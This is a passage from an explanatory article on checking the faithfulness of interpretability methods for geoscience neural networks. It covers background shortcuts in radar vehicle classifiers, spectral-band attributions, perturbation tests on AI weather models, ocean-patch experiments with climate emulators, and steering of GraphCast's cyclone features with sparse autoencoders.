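| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most accurate of the eight networks, also relied most on the background. Test accuracy could not reveal this reliance because the test images contained the same shortcut. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle region had a negative contribution for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the grass, which means that the vehicle itself counted against the correct answer.

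Li and colleagues then weakened the shortcut. They suspected that networks used the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the background:

ratio = 20 · log₁₀(vehicle brightness / background brightness).

They gave each image a new ratio, chosen at random from the same narrow range for every vehicle type, by multiplying the background by

α = 10^((old ratio − new ratio)/20).

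For example, a vehicle seven times as bright as the grass has a ratio of 16.9 decibels. An α of about 1.76 lowers the ratio to 12 decibels, which leaves the vehicle about four times as bright as the grass. This adjustment removes the connection between brightness and vehicle type but preserves the texture of the grass.

The background's share fell, as expected if the Shapley values were faithful and the networks had used brightness. The larger networks still relied substantially on the background, and Li and colleagues infer that they had memorised its texture. The correct shares are unknown, and they depend on the noise used to fill in absent regions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for any particular percentage.

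Adding a known shortcut to the training data would make the test more exact. A researcher could add a faint stripe, like a sensor fault, to 95% of the forest images used for training, then add the same stripe to images of other land after training. If the network now classifies those images as forest, it relies on the stripe, and a faithful heatmap should highlight it. If the predictions do not change, the network has not learned the shortcut, and a heatmap that does not highlight the stripe is correct.

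Shortcuts from season, location or sensor calibration would be harder to see on a heatmap than a stripe. Suppose most vineyard images were taken in summer, when the light is stronger. A network could recognise vineyards by the brightness of the whole image, and a faithful heatmap would spread the attribution everywhere without showing that brightness was the reason. Looking at many images together could help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises heatmaps over named image regions, such as sky or grass, to reveal shortcuts that a few examples might not. But a summary by region would still not distinguish a vineyard's brightness from its texture.

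### Checking bands against the spectrum of a plant

Researchers can compare attributions for separate spectral bands with radiative physics. The European Sentinel-2 satellites measure visible, red-edge, near-infrared and short-wave infrared light. The red edge is the range between red and near-infrared where the reflectance of leaves rises steeply. Water in leaves absorbs short-wave infrared light, so those bands respond to moisture.

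Attributions depend on the choice of baseline even when a network uses this physics in a simple way. Suppose a network identifies vegetation by subtracting red reflectance from near-infrared reflectance. A forest pixel has reflectances of 0.03 in red and 0.40 in near-infrared, and the average pixel has 0.10 and 0.25.

| Baseline | Contribution of red | Contribution of near-infrared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
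| Zero in both bands | −0.03 | +0.40 | 0.37 |
| Average pixel | +0.07 | +0.15 | 0.22 |

The forest's darkness in the red band counts as evidence for vegetation when the baseline is the average pixel, but the red band counts slightly against vegetation when the baseline is zero. Klotz and colleagues note that zero is also unrealistic in near-infrared bands, where a sensor always receives some radiation.

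Ma and colleagues also trained a network on EuroSAT, a collection of Sentinel-2 images of ten kinds of land. For vegetation, their method gave the red-edge and near-infrared bands the most attribution and ranked the red band low. In their view, this matches the known spectrum of plants, which is low in red and high in near-infrared. But a band with low reflectance can still be important. In the example above, the red band is dark but provides almost a third of the evidence when the baseline is an average pixel.

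For burn scars, each method's score measured how often its top-ranked bands included those that scientists use in established spectral indices. Fire destroys leaves, which lowers near-infrared reflectance and raises short-wave infrared reflectance. The published scores are consistent with each being the share of three expected bands found among the top one, three or five. If so, chance alone would give the scores in the second column.

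| Bands counted, out of six | Random order | Ma and colleagues' method | Expected Gradients | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Top three | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Top five | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Both methods nearly always ranked an expected band first, but the score for the top five bands was 0.89, only slightly above the 0.83 that a random order would get. A low score would not prove an explanation wrong, since the network may have found the same information in other bands.

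In studies of plants, the bands with the highest attributions often look plausible. In *Exploring Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Forest Classification* (2026), a red-edge band and a short-wave infrared band had the highest attributions for identifying tree species. Attributions for beech peaked around the end of April, about when beech leaves open in much of Europe. *XAI-Guided Enhancement of Vegetation Indices for Crop Mapping* (2024) also found that one red-edge and one short-wave infrared band ranked highest. Its network classified only 67% of the validation data correctly, so a network can rely on plausible bands and still make many errors.

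Researchers can also find a physical explanation when an attribution differs from theory. *Turning spectra into images improves plant trait retrieval with 2D-CNNs* (2026) compares a network with radiative-transfer theory, which describes how a plant canopy scatters and absorbs light. For leaf mass per unit area, the theoretical sensitivity peaks near a wavelength of 1,073 nanometres, but the network relied mostly on wavelengths near 2,144 nanometres. The paper explains that cellulose and lignin absorb light there, so the network was using a more specific sign of leaf material. This is plausible, but a peak at 1,073 nanometres would also have counted as agreement with physics.

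### Two equally accurate networks with opposite results

Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, tested whether plausible band rankings help researchers choose bands. They trained a network to map seven crops in France from a season of ten-band Sentinel-2 images, then ranked the bands with occlusion, sampled Shapley values and GradientSHAP, an approximation of Expected Gradients. All three methods gave high ranks to the bands that respond most to vegetation. But for individual crops, the correlation between the Shapley and GradientSHAP rankings averaged only 0.09.

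Removing bands in order of their Shapley or occlusion rank also reduced the network's confidence much faster than removing them at random. GradientSHAP's ranking did no better than a random order when zeros replaced the removed bands, even though its top five bands looked as sensible as those of the other methods.

The team then retrained the network from scratch on only the five highest-ranked or five lowest-ranked bands, using the Shapley rankings from each of two networks, Run A and Run B. These two runs had the same code, settings and random seed, but small differences in the graphics processor's calculations gave them different weights. Their accuracy was almost identical. The table gives the intersection over union for the crop maps, averaged over the seven crops and five retrained networks.

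| Bands used | Run A's ranking | Run B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| Five lowest | 0.905 | 0.898 |

Networks with all ten bands scored 0.911. Following Run A's ranking gave a worse map than doing the opposite, while following Run B's gave a better one. The two top-five lists differ by one band, with Run A's including a second short-wave infrared band where Run B's has a red-edge band. When Run A's bands were ranked by the size of their contributions, ignoring the sign, following the ranking gave a better map than doing the opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant.

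The bands overlap so much in what they measure that almost any five are enough. Tahiliani and colleagues measured the overlap with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the chosen bands. PR is 1 if five bands are perfectly correlated and 5 if they are all uncorrelated. For two bands with a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so PR is 4/3.62, or about 1.1. Across all 252 possible sets of five bands, it was between 1.35 and 2.62. Even Run A's five lowest-ranked bands included two from the red edge and one from the near-infrared, so they still contained much of the information about vegetation.

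These results do not show that the Shapley values were unfaithful, because those values describe the original networks rather than the retrained ones, as in remove-and-retrain. With all 18 crop classes in the dataset, the top five bands did slightly better than the bottom five, but the difference was not significant. The experiment shows that a ranking can match plant physics and pass a deletion test without identifying the bands a satellite needs. Tahiliani and colleagues recommend ranking the bands with at least two trained networks and retraining on several subsets before choosing.

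### Estimating radar echoes from clouds and lightning

The radiative mechanism can be checked more closely in a network that estimates a physical quantity than in one that classifies land types. In *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020) trained a convolutional network called GREMLIN to estimate the reflectivity that a ground-based weather radar would measure, using three infrared channels and a lightning map from the GOES-16 weather satellite. On 448 validation samples, its typical error was 5.3 dBZ (decibels of reflectivity), and it explained 74% of the variance.

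Infrared images mainly show the tops of thick clouds, whereas radar detects rain and ice inside them. The coldest cloud tops did not reliably mark the strongest radar echoes, so the team wanted to know how GREMLIN located those echoes. They applied LRP to one output pixel near strong lightning. In all four input channels, the relevance was concentrated where lightning had occurred. When they set the lightning channel to zero and repeated the analysis, the relevance moved to places where the infrared brightness changed sharply, such as the edges of cold cloud tops.

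Part of the first result was probably unavoidable, because most LRP rules give no relevance to an input of zero, so the lightning channel could receive relevance only where there was lightning. The concentration in the infrared channels is more informative, though it may partly reflect how LRP divides relevance among channels at the same location. The shift after the lightning was removed is better evidence, and Hilburn and colleagues tested it in two ways that did not rely on LRP.

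First, they trained simpler networks without some of the information. A network given the main infrared channel one pixel at a time missed every echo above 35 dBZ in an example storm. Including neighbouring pixels raised the detection rate to 24%, and adding lightning data more than doubled that. Over all the validation samples, errors for the strongest echoes were as large as 25 dBZ with neither neighbouring pixels nor lightning data, about 15 dBZ with lightning data alone and about 12 dBZ with both.

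Second, they gave GREMLIN thousands of artificial storms, each made of a broad cold cloud with a smaller, colder dome on top. Sharper edges produced stronger estimated echoes. The storms with the strongest echoes looked like real thunderstorms, with a small dome near the edge of a wide cloud, while those with weak echoes tended to look physically unrealistic. The test confirms that GREMLIN responds to sharp changes in brightness and measures how strong that response is.

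These cues have a physical basis. A strong updraft builds a dome above the cloud, separates electric charge and holds up large drops and hailstones that reflect radar waves. Simple theory implies that the lightning rate rises with the fifth power of updraft speed and radar reflectivity with the twelfth. Doubling the updraft speed would produce 32 times as much lightning and raise reflectivity by about 36 dBZ. GREMLIN, however, responded more to the presence of lightning than to its amount, so it had learned that lightning marks strong updrafts but had not learned this scaling.

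Lightning is also a proxy, like the sea temperature in the example of the hidden wind. It does not cause the radar echo, and deleting it from the input would not weaken the real storm. A proxy is acceptable for estimating an echo from observations as long as its relation to the updraft holds. Hilburn and colleagues trained GREMLIN on warm-season storms over the central and eastern United States, and note that storms and lightning differ over the ocean. If storms there produce less lightning for the same amount of rain, GREMLIN could underestimate them. Researchers could check this against radar observations from the Caribbean, Hawaii and Guam.

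## Tests that intervene on inputs or on the model's internal features

Hilburn and colleagues learned most about GREMLIN by changing its input and watching its output. An intervention like this can separate factors that normally occur together, which an inspection, such as reading a heatmap, cannot do. For example, real hurricanes combine low pressure with moist air, so it is hard to tell from an archive of forecasts whether a network relies on both. A researcher can find out by removing the moisture, keeping the pressure pattern and running the network again.

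| What the researcher changes | Example | What a response shows |
|---|---|---|
| The network's input | Warm a patch of ocean in an AI climate model | The network's output depends on that patch |
| The network's internal state | Strengthen an internal signal that accompanies cyclones | The network's calculation depends on that signal |
| The same quantity in a physical model or the world | Warm the same patch in a physical climate model | The physical model, or the world, depends on that patch |

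### Textbook disturbances in an AI weather model

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather four problems whose outcomes meteorologists know from theory and observation. A disturbance is easiest to follow against a background that does not change. Left alone, though, the network alters even an average atmosphere x̄ at every step, so Hakim and Masanam subtracted that alteration:

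x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here N(x) is the network's forecast from state x, and f is a steady term added only in the heating experiment. If x(t) equals x̄ and f is zero, the result is x̄ again, so anything that develops must come from the disturbance.

| Disturbance | Response in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 K per day in the tropics around 120°E | Converging winds along the equator, rotating circulations on either side of it, and waves that spread into both hemispheres |
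| A trough of low pressure east of Japan in winter | A surface cyclone east of the trough within two days, then smaller ones to the west |
| A dip in the 500 hPa height, with no wind | Air that flowed towards the dip and then turned to circle it |
| A weak low in the tropical Atlantic in late summer | A hurricane, if the pressure started more than about 5 hPa below normal |

Local disturbances in Pangu-Weather spread gradually, as they do in the atmosphere, where winds and waves carry signals outwards at limited speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the network's training prevents this.

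The dip without wind was a particularly hard test because its lack of balance between wind and pressure was unlike anything in the training data. After one hour, air was flowing towards the dip at about 5 m/s. After three hours, the flow had reached about 10 m/s and was turning to the right. After six hours, it was almost parallel to the height contours, and the depth of the dip had shrunk from 100 metres to 58. The Earth's rotation deflects moving air in this way, and a quarter turn at 40°N should take about nine hours. When the dip was on the equator, the wind turned more slowly, and in opposite directions on the two sides of the equator.

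The hurricane experiment comes closest to testing a driver. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. When Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero, a low died away instead of intensifying rapidly as it otherwise did.

These results are good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned more than a catalogue of past weather maps. However, the study compared the model's responses with published descriptions, not with a physical model started from the same state, so a response with the right shape but the wrong size could pass. All four disturbances were also broad, so they were an easier test than the single-point change that stayed in place in GraphCast's jet stream. The two that started storms also followed observed relationships between variables, which made them look more like real weather.

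Pangu-Weather's ordinary forecasts also have a fault that these experiments would not easily reveal. According to *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), the part of the wind that is not in balance with the pressure field is too weak and weakens further as the forecast goes on. This part is small, but it accompanies the rising air that produces rain.

### Warming one patch of ocean at a time

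Climate emulators are networks that imitate a climate model, or a reconstruction of past weather, and can simulate decades. In many of them, the user sets the sea-surface temperature, so they can warm one patch of ocean and leave the rest unchanged. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) did this with the Allen Institute for AI's Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE) in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, to find out how warming in each part of the ocean changes the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because greenhouse gases and aerosols alter the balance at the same time.

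The experiments warmed and cooled 109 patches of the ocean surface, one at a time, by 2 degrees at the centre. Each run lasted 12 years, and the analysis excluded the first two. The sensitivity for a patch is the change in the global radiation balance divided by the average warming of the ice-free ocean. A 2-degree patch in the tropics raises that average by only about 0.016 degrees. If the Earth then loses an extra 0.16 W/m², the sensitivity is −10 W/m² per degree.

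A version of ACE trained on ERA5 gave a map similar to the average of five physical climate models, though with weaker local responses. Warming the western tropical Pacific made the Earth lose energy, and warming the subtropical eastern Pacific made it gain energy. Both results make physical sense. Warm water in the west heats the upper air over the eastern Pacific, which stabilises the air below and favours low clouds that reflect sunlight. Warm water in the east reduces those clouds directly. A version trained on output from a physical climate model gave a similar map, but one trained on output from a weather-forecasting model gave a noisy map with the wrong sign in the subtropical eastern Pacific.

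Van Loon and colleagues multiplied the sensitivities by observed changes in sea temperature since 1870 and added up the results. The Earth should lose more energy to space as the ocean warms, but the total from the ERA5 version showed no such trend, even though its map was plausible. When they used warm and cold patches separately, the noisy version's totals were comparable to those of the physical models, perhaps because its regional errors cancelled.

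The physical models also disagree with one another, and nobody knows the true map. In *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by warming the same patches in an emulator and in the model it imitates, the US Department of Energy's EAMv3. They trained the emulator on 51 years that EAMv3 had simulated with historical sea temperatures. In the three patches they examined closely, the emulator reproduced the regional changes in radiation well, even though it does not represent clouds. Across all the patches, however, the correlation between the two sensitivity maps was only 0.53.

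The global effect of a patch is hard to reproduce because large regional gains and losses nearly cancel. For those three patches, the net effect was less than 0.5 W/m², while natural year-to-year variation has a standard deviation of about 0.2 W/m². Even a perfect emulator would therefore have scored below 1. Wu and colleagues estimated that chance could explain differences of up to about 8 W/m² per degree between the maps. The differences for many tropical patches exceeded that limit, with the largest errors in the northeastern Pacific.

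They suspect that 51 years of data contain too few patterns of sea temperature to determine the effect of each patch, which is again the problem of correlated inputs. They also used only the best of four training runs, so it is unclear how much the map would vary between emulators of similar skill.

Their training data did have the advantage that EAMv3 used prescribed sea temperatures, which the simulated winds could not change. In the real record behind ERA5, winds and sea temperatures affect each other, so an emulator trained on it can treat a wind that warmed the sea as an effect of the warm sea.

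Gradients could replace thousands of simulated years with a few hours of computing. Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, tried this with Climate in a Bottle (cBottle), a generative model that produces a complete atmosphere for a given date, time and map of sea temperatures. They first checked the gradients against the model's own output. If c is the map of sea temperatures, τ the day of the year and ζ the time of day, small changes should alter a quantity q by

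δq ≈ (∂q/∂c) · δc + (∂q/∂τ) · δτ + (∂q/∂ζ) · δζ.

For yearly averages of the global radiation balance, the typical error of this prediction was only 0.07 W/m². But the sensitivities in the Pacific were 10 to 100 times those in patch experiments with physical models. Dobra and colleagues suggest that cBottle may depend so strongly on the date that the temperature gradients alone are incomplete. The gradients were faithful to cBottle, but their physical realism is doubtful, as it was for three of the four networks that imitated a convecting fluid.

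### Looking for cyclones inside GraphCast

To intervene inside a network, researchers first need to find something worth changing. GraphCast describes the atmosphere internally with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe, and updates them in 16 layers. A single one of these numbers often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers, v, as a sum of a few learned patterns:

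v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆ + b.

Each pattern w is called a feature, its multiplier α is the feature's activation at that point, and b is a constant. In the GraphCast studies, at most 32 of the 4,096 activations can be nonzero at any point. The autoencoder learns the features that reproduce v most closely, without any information about what they mean. Researchers then look at where each feature is active.

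MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained autoencoders on the eighth layer of a weather model, using 40 years of ERA5 data. They used each feature the autoencoders learned to predict which points lay inside tropical cyclones that people had outlined, and scored the match with F1. If a feature marks 10 points, a cyclone covers 10 and they share 5, F1 is 2 × 5/(10 + 10) = 0.5. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the layer's 512 original numbers. The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, where one original number scored 0.30. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a persistent weather pattern stalls the usual westerly flow.

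As a control, they trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also followed daily and seasonal cycles, so those cycles alone are not evidence that GraphCast has learned anything. But the control's features were mostly active over particular regions, while the trained network's features corresponded much more closely to weather.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined whether other autoencoders would find the same thing. They trained five at each of the 16 layers from different random starts, and compared the features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 times in 2018 and 2019. They used three criteria:

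- For position, they calculated the F1 overlap between a feature's active points and the area of strong wind.
- For intensity, they rescaled the feature's peak activation and the depth of the low pressure to the same range and took the difference.
- For structure, they calculated the rank correlation between activation and the pressure pattern near the centre.

In the eighth layer, the best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.35 to 0.51, depending on the autoencoder, and its lead over the next feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. To estimate how many features share a relation, the team used the participation ratio, which Tahiliani and colleagues had applied to satellite bands. The ratio is 1 if one feature accounts for the whole relation and 10 if ten features share it equally. In the autoencoder the team examined most closely, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and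 about 700 for intensity. These results make it doubtful that GraphCast has a single cyclone feature, so a researcher who alters one feature may be changing only part of the network's information about the storm.

From the eighth layer onwards, the best features matched a cyclone's position six hours later better than its present position, as one would expect if the model were partway through computing a forecast. Beylich, Tempest and Selz (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, translated the internal states of GraphCast and two other models back into weather maps and found that successive layers refine the forecast from large scales to small ones. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, found combinations of GraphCast's internal numbers that resemble maps of humidity. All of these studies observed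 the models' internal features without changing them, and Liu and colleagues caution that such a match does not show that GraphCast relies on a feature.

### Turning a feature up or down

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether GraphCast relies on feature 3243. They started a ten-day forecast on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida began to intensify rapidly. At every step, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5. They did not change the part of the internal state that the autoencoder could not reproduce. Higher values of γ produced a stronger hurricane on roughly the same path, except that at 0.5 the storm grew out of control.

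They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around a hurricane, the pressure gradient should roughly balance the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f · v,

where g is gravity, Z the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, v the wind around it and f the strength of the Coriolis effect. For moderate changes, this balance held, so the stronger winds came with a suitably steeper pressure gradient. MacMillan and Ouellette note that GraphCast might have repaired an unphysical change on its own, in which case the balance says little about the feature.

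Balance is also a weak test of realism. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) describes a two-year run of Pangu-Weather in which the vertical balance between pressure and the weight of the air held about as well as in ERA5, but by the second year the air at 850 hPa was 8.4 K too cold.

Another possibility is that any change of similar size would have altered the storm. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, addressed this with controls. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder and seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. One feature tends to be active where air is rising strongly, a sign of convection, and another where the air at low levels rotates. Within 1,500 km of each storm's initial position, they changed the activation a to

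a + (k − 1) · max(a − a₀, 0),

where a₀ is the usual activation on storm-free days. Setting k to 0 removes the excess due to the storm, and setting it to 3 triples that excess.

Removing the excess reduced the deepening of the forecast storms by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. For control features that are active about as often worldwide, the median reduction was below 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, the control features were only about 2% as active as the group of convection features, so removing their excess hardly changed GraphCast's internal state. A random change of the same size as the one being tested is a fairer control, but Gu and Last ran it only for the convection group.

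GraphCast usually makes intense cyclones too weak, and amplifying the features could reduce this error. When k was chosen in hindsight for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. When k was chosen from the other six storms, it raised the median error from 6.4 to 7.4 hPa. Amplifying the rotation feature lowered the median error to 2.5 hPa, but simply correcting for the average error in the other storms lowered it slightly more, to 2.3 hPa. Almost anything that deepens storms will help a model that makes them too shallow, so the improvement is weak evidence that either feature represents the process it is named after.

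Gu and Last also found that a feature can be important without physical meaning. Some features stay at the same points of GraphCast's internal mesh when researchers rotate the weather around the globe, so they reflect the mesh rather than the weather. Removing one of them raised the two-day forecast error for 500 hPa height by 19%, while removing a feature with similar coverage made almost no difference.

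Researchers can also steer a model without an autoencoder. In *Physics Steering*, Fear and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of a foundation model for physical simulations in two contrasting regimes and calculated the difference. Adding this difference to the model's internal state during a prediction induced or removed particular physical features of the simulation.

### From the network's storm to a real one

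These experiments show that GraphCast's forecasts depend on the altered features, but not that real storms deepen for the same reason. Gu and Last named each feature after a process it is associated with, and they stress that this association does not establish that the feature represents the process. If the convection feature actually responded to a wind pattern that usually accompanies rising air, amplifying the feature would still deepen the forecast storm, just as warming the sea patch raised the forecast in the hidden-wind example.

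A matching physical experiment is harder to design for a feature than for a patch of ocean, because an activation is not a quantity in the atmosphere. A researcher could amplify the feature for a single step, record how the forecast temperature, humidity, wind and pressure change, and add the same changes to a physical model's initial state. Comparing how the storm then develops in the two models would test whether GraphCast responds correctly to the altered weather.

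Researchers could test the feature's label by adding convective heating to the storm in the physical model and checking whether the weather changes as it does when they amplify the feature. Observations could also help where one factor varies naturally while others stay similar, as in storms with similar winds but drier surroundings. ERA5 would be a poor reference for this comparison because its minimum pressures for Gu and Last's seven storms are more than 40 hPa too high.

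### Beyond the range of the training data

Breaking the usual correlations can put a network in states unlike any in its training data. A realistic response in such a state is strong evidence, because the network could not have copied it from that data. One of the ACE versions that gave a realistic patch map had been trained on the same seasonal cycle of sea temperatures repeated every year. In large parts of the tropics, that cycle spans less than 2 degrees, so the patches took the model well outside its training data.

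An unrealistic response is harder to interpret. When Gu and Last tripled the convection feature's excess in Typhoon Haishen, the pressure error rose from 4.9 to 16.1 hPa. GraphCast may have learned the wrong physics, or the change may have produced an internal state that never arose in training. Researchers can narrow down the cause by starting with small changes in both directions and increasing them until the response stops varying smoothly.

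Models used for climate projections, though, are meant to simulate large changes. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compared AI models in simulations with the whole ocean surface warmed by 2 and 4 degrees. In the physical model GFDL-CM4, the reference for the larger change, land warmed more than the sea, as theory predicts. NeuralGCM and another AI model, DLESyM, came fairly close to this. ArchesWeather lacked the extra warming over land, and cBottle and a recent version of ACE underestimated the warming even over the ocean.

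Agreement with the historical record cannot replace such experiments. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) examines eight emulators that received only observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Most simulated a cooling stratosphere, although nothing in their inputs could have caused the cooling. One reproduced a regular cycle in the stratospheric winds only for the years it was trained on.

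*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) helps to locate the source of errors by comparing each emulator with its parent, the model or dataset it imitates, and with an unrelated physical model that has the same sea temperatures. If the emulator and its parent share an error, the emulator probably inherited it, but an error that only the emulator makes probably arose in training. The unrelated model shows how much physical models differ even without emulation.

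Researchers can also change a cause while keeping the states close to those in the training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) applies the conditions of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, to an ocean emulator. The Earth's orbit was different then, which shifted atmospheric patterns but changed average conditions only modestly. The emulator reproduced the average response and the variability that the physical model CESM2 simulates for this climate.

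### The same change in physical and AI models

Most of these studies tested one network or one family of networks. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the archive of the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, which allows broader comparisons. By July 2026, the archive held 42 contributions from 11 institutions, including physical models, AI models and hybrids, in which an AI model's large-scale forecast guides a physical model. The core experiment consists of ten-day forecasts from 122 start dates in 2024.

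The project asks for forecasts started from each centre's own analysis and from ECMWF's analysis. The difference between the two analyses is a realistic change to the input. The Canadian and US centres have contributed both a physical model and an AI model, so researchers can compare how the two kinds of model respond to the same change on many days.

Starting from ECMWF's analysis improved the forecasts of all the physical models, and those of the Canadian and US AI models at three to seven days. But these AI models were trained partly on ECMWF analyses, so they may have done better only because the input was familiar. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect a German AI model, trained on different data, to help settle the question.

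Differences in smoothness complicate the comparison. After ten days, all the AI models had too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 km. The Chinese model had the lowest temperature errors beyond a week because it suppressed features it could not predict. Researchers would therefore need to compare responses separately at large and small scales, or they might mistake smoothing for a missing physical process.

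The two analyses also differ all over the globe, so even closely matching responses would not show which region caused them. The archive contains finished forecasts, which can't show what would have happened if one patch of ocean had been warmer. The participating centres could find out by testing the same local changes in all three kinds of model, as climate modellers already do with patches of ocean.
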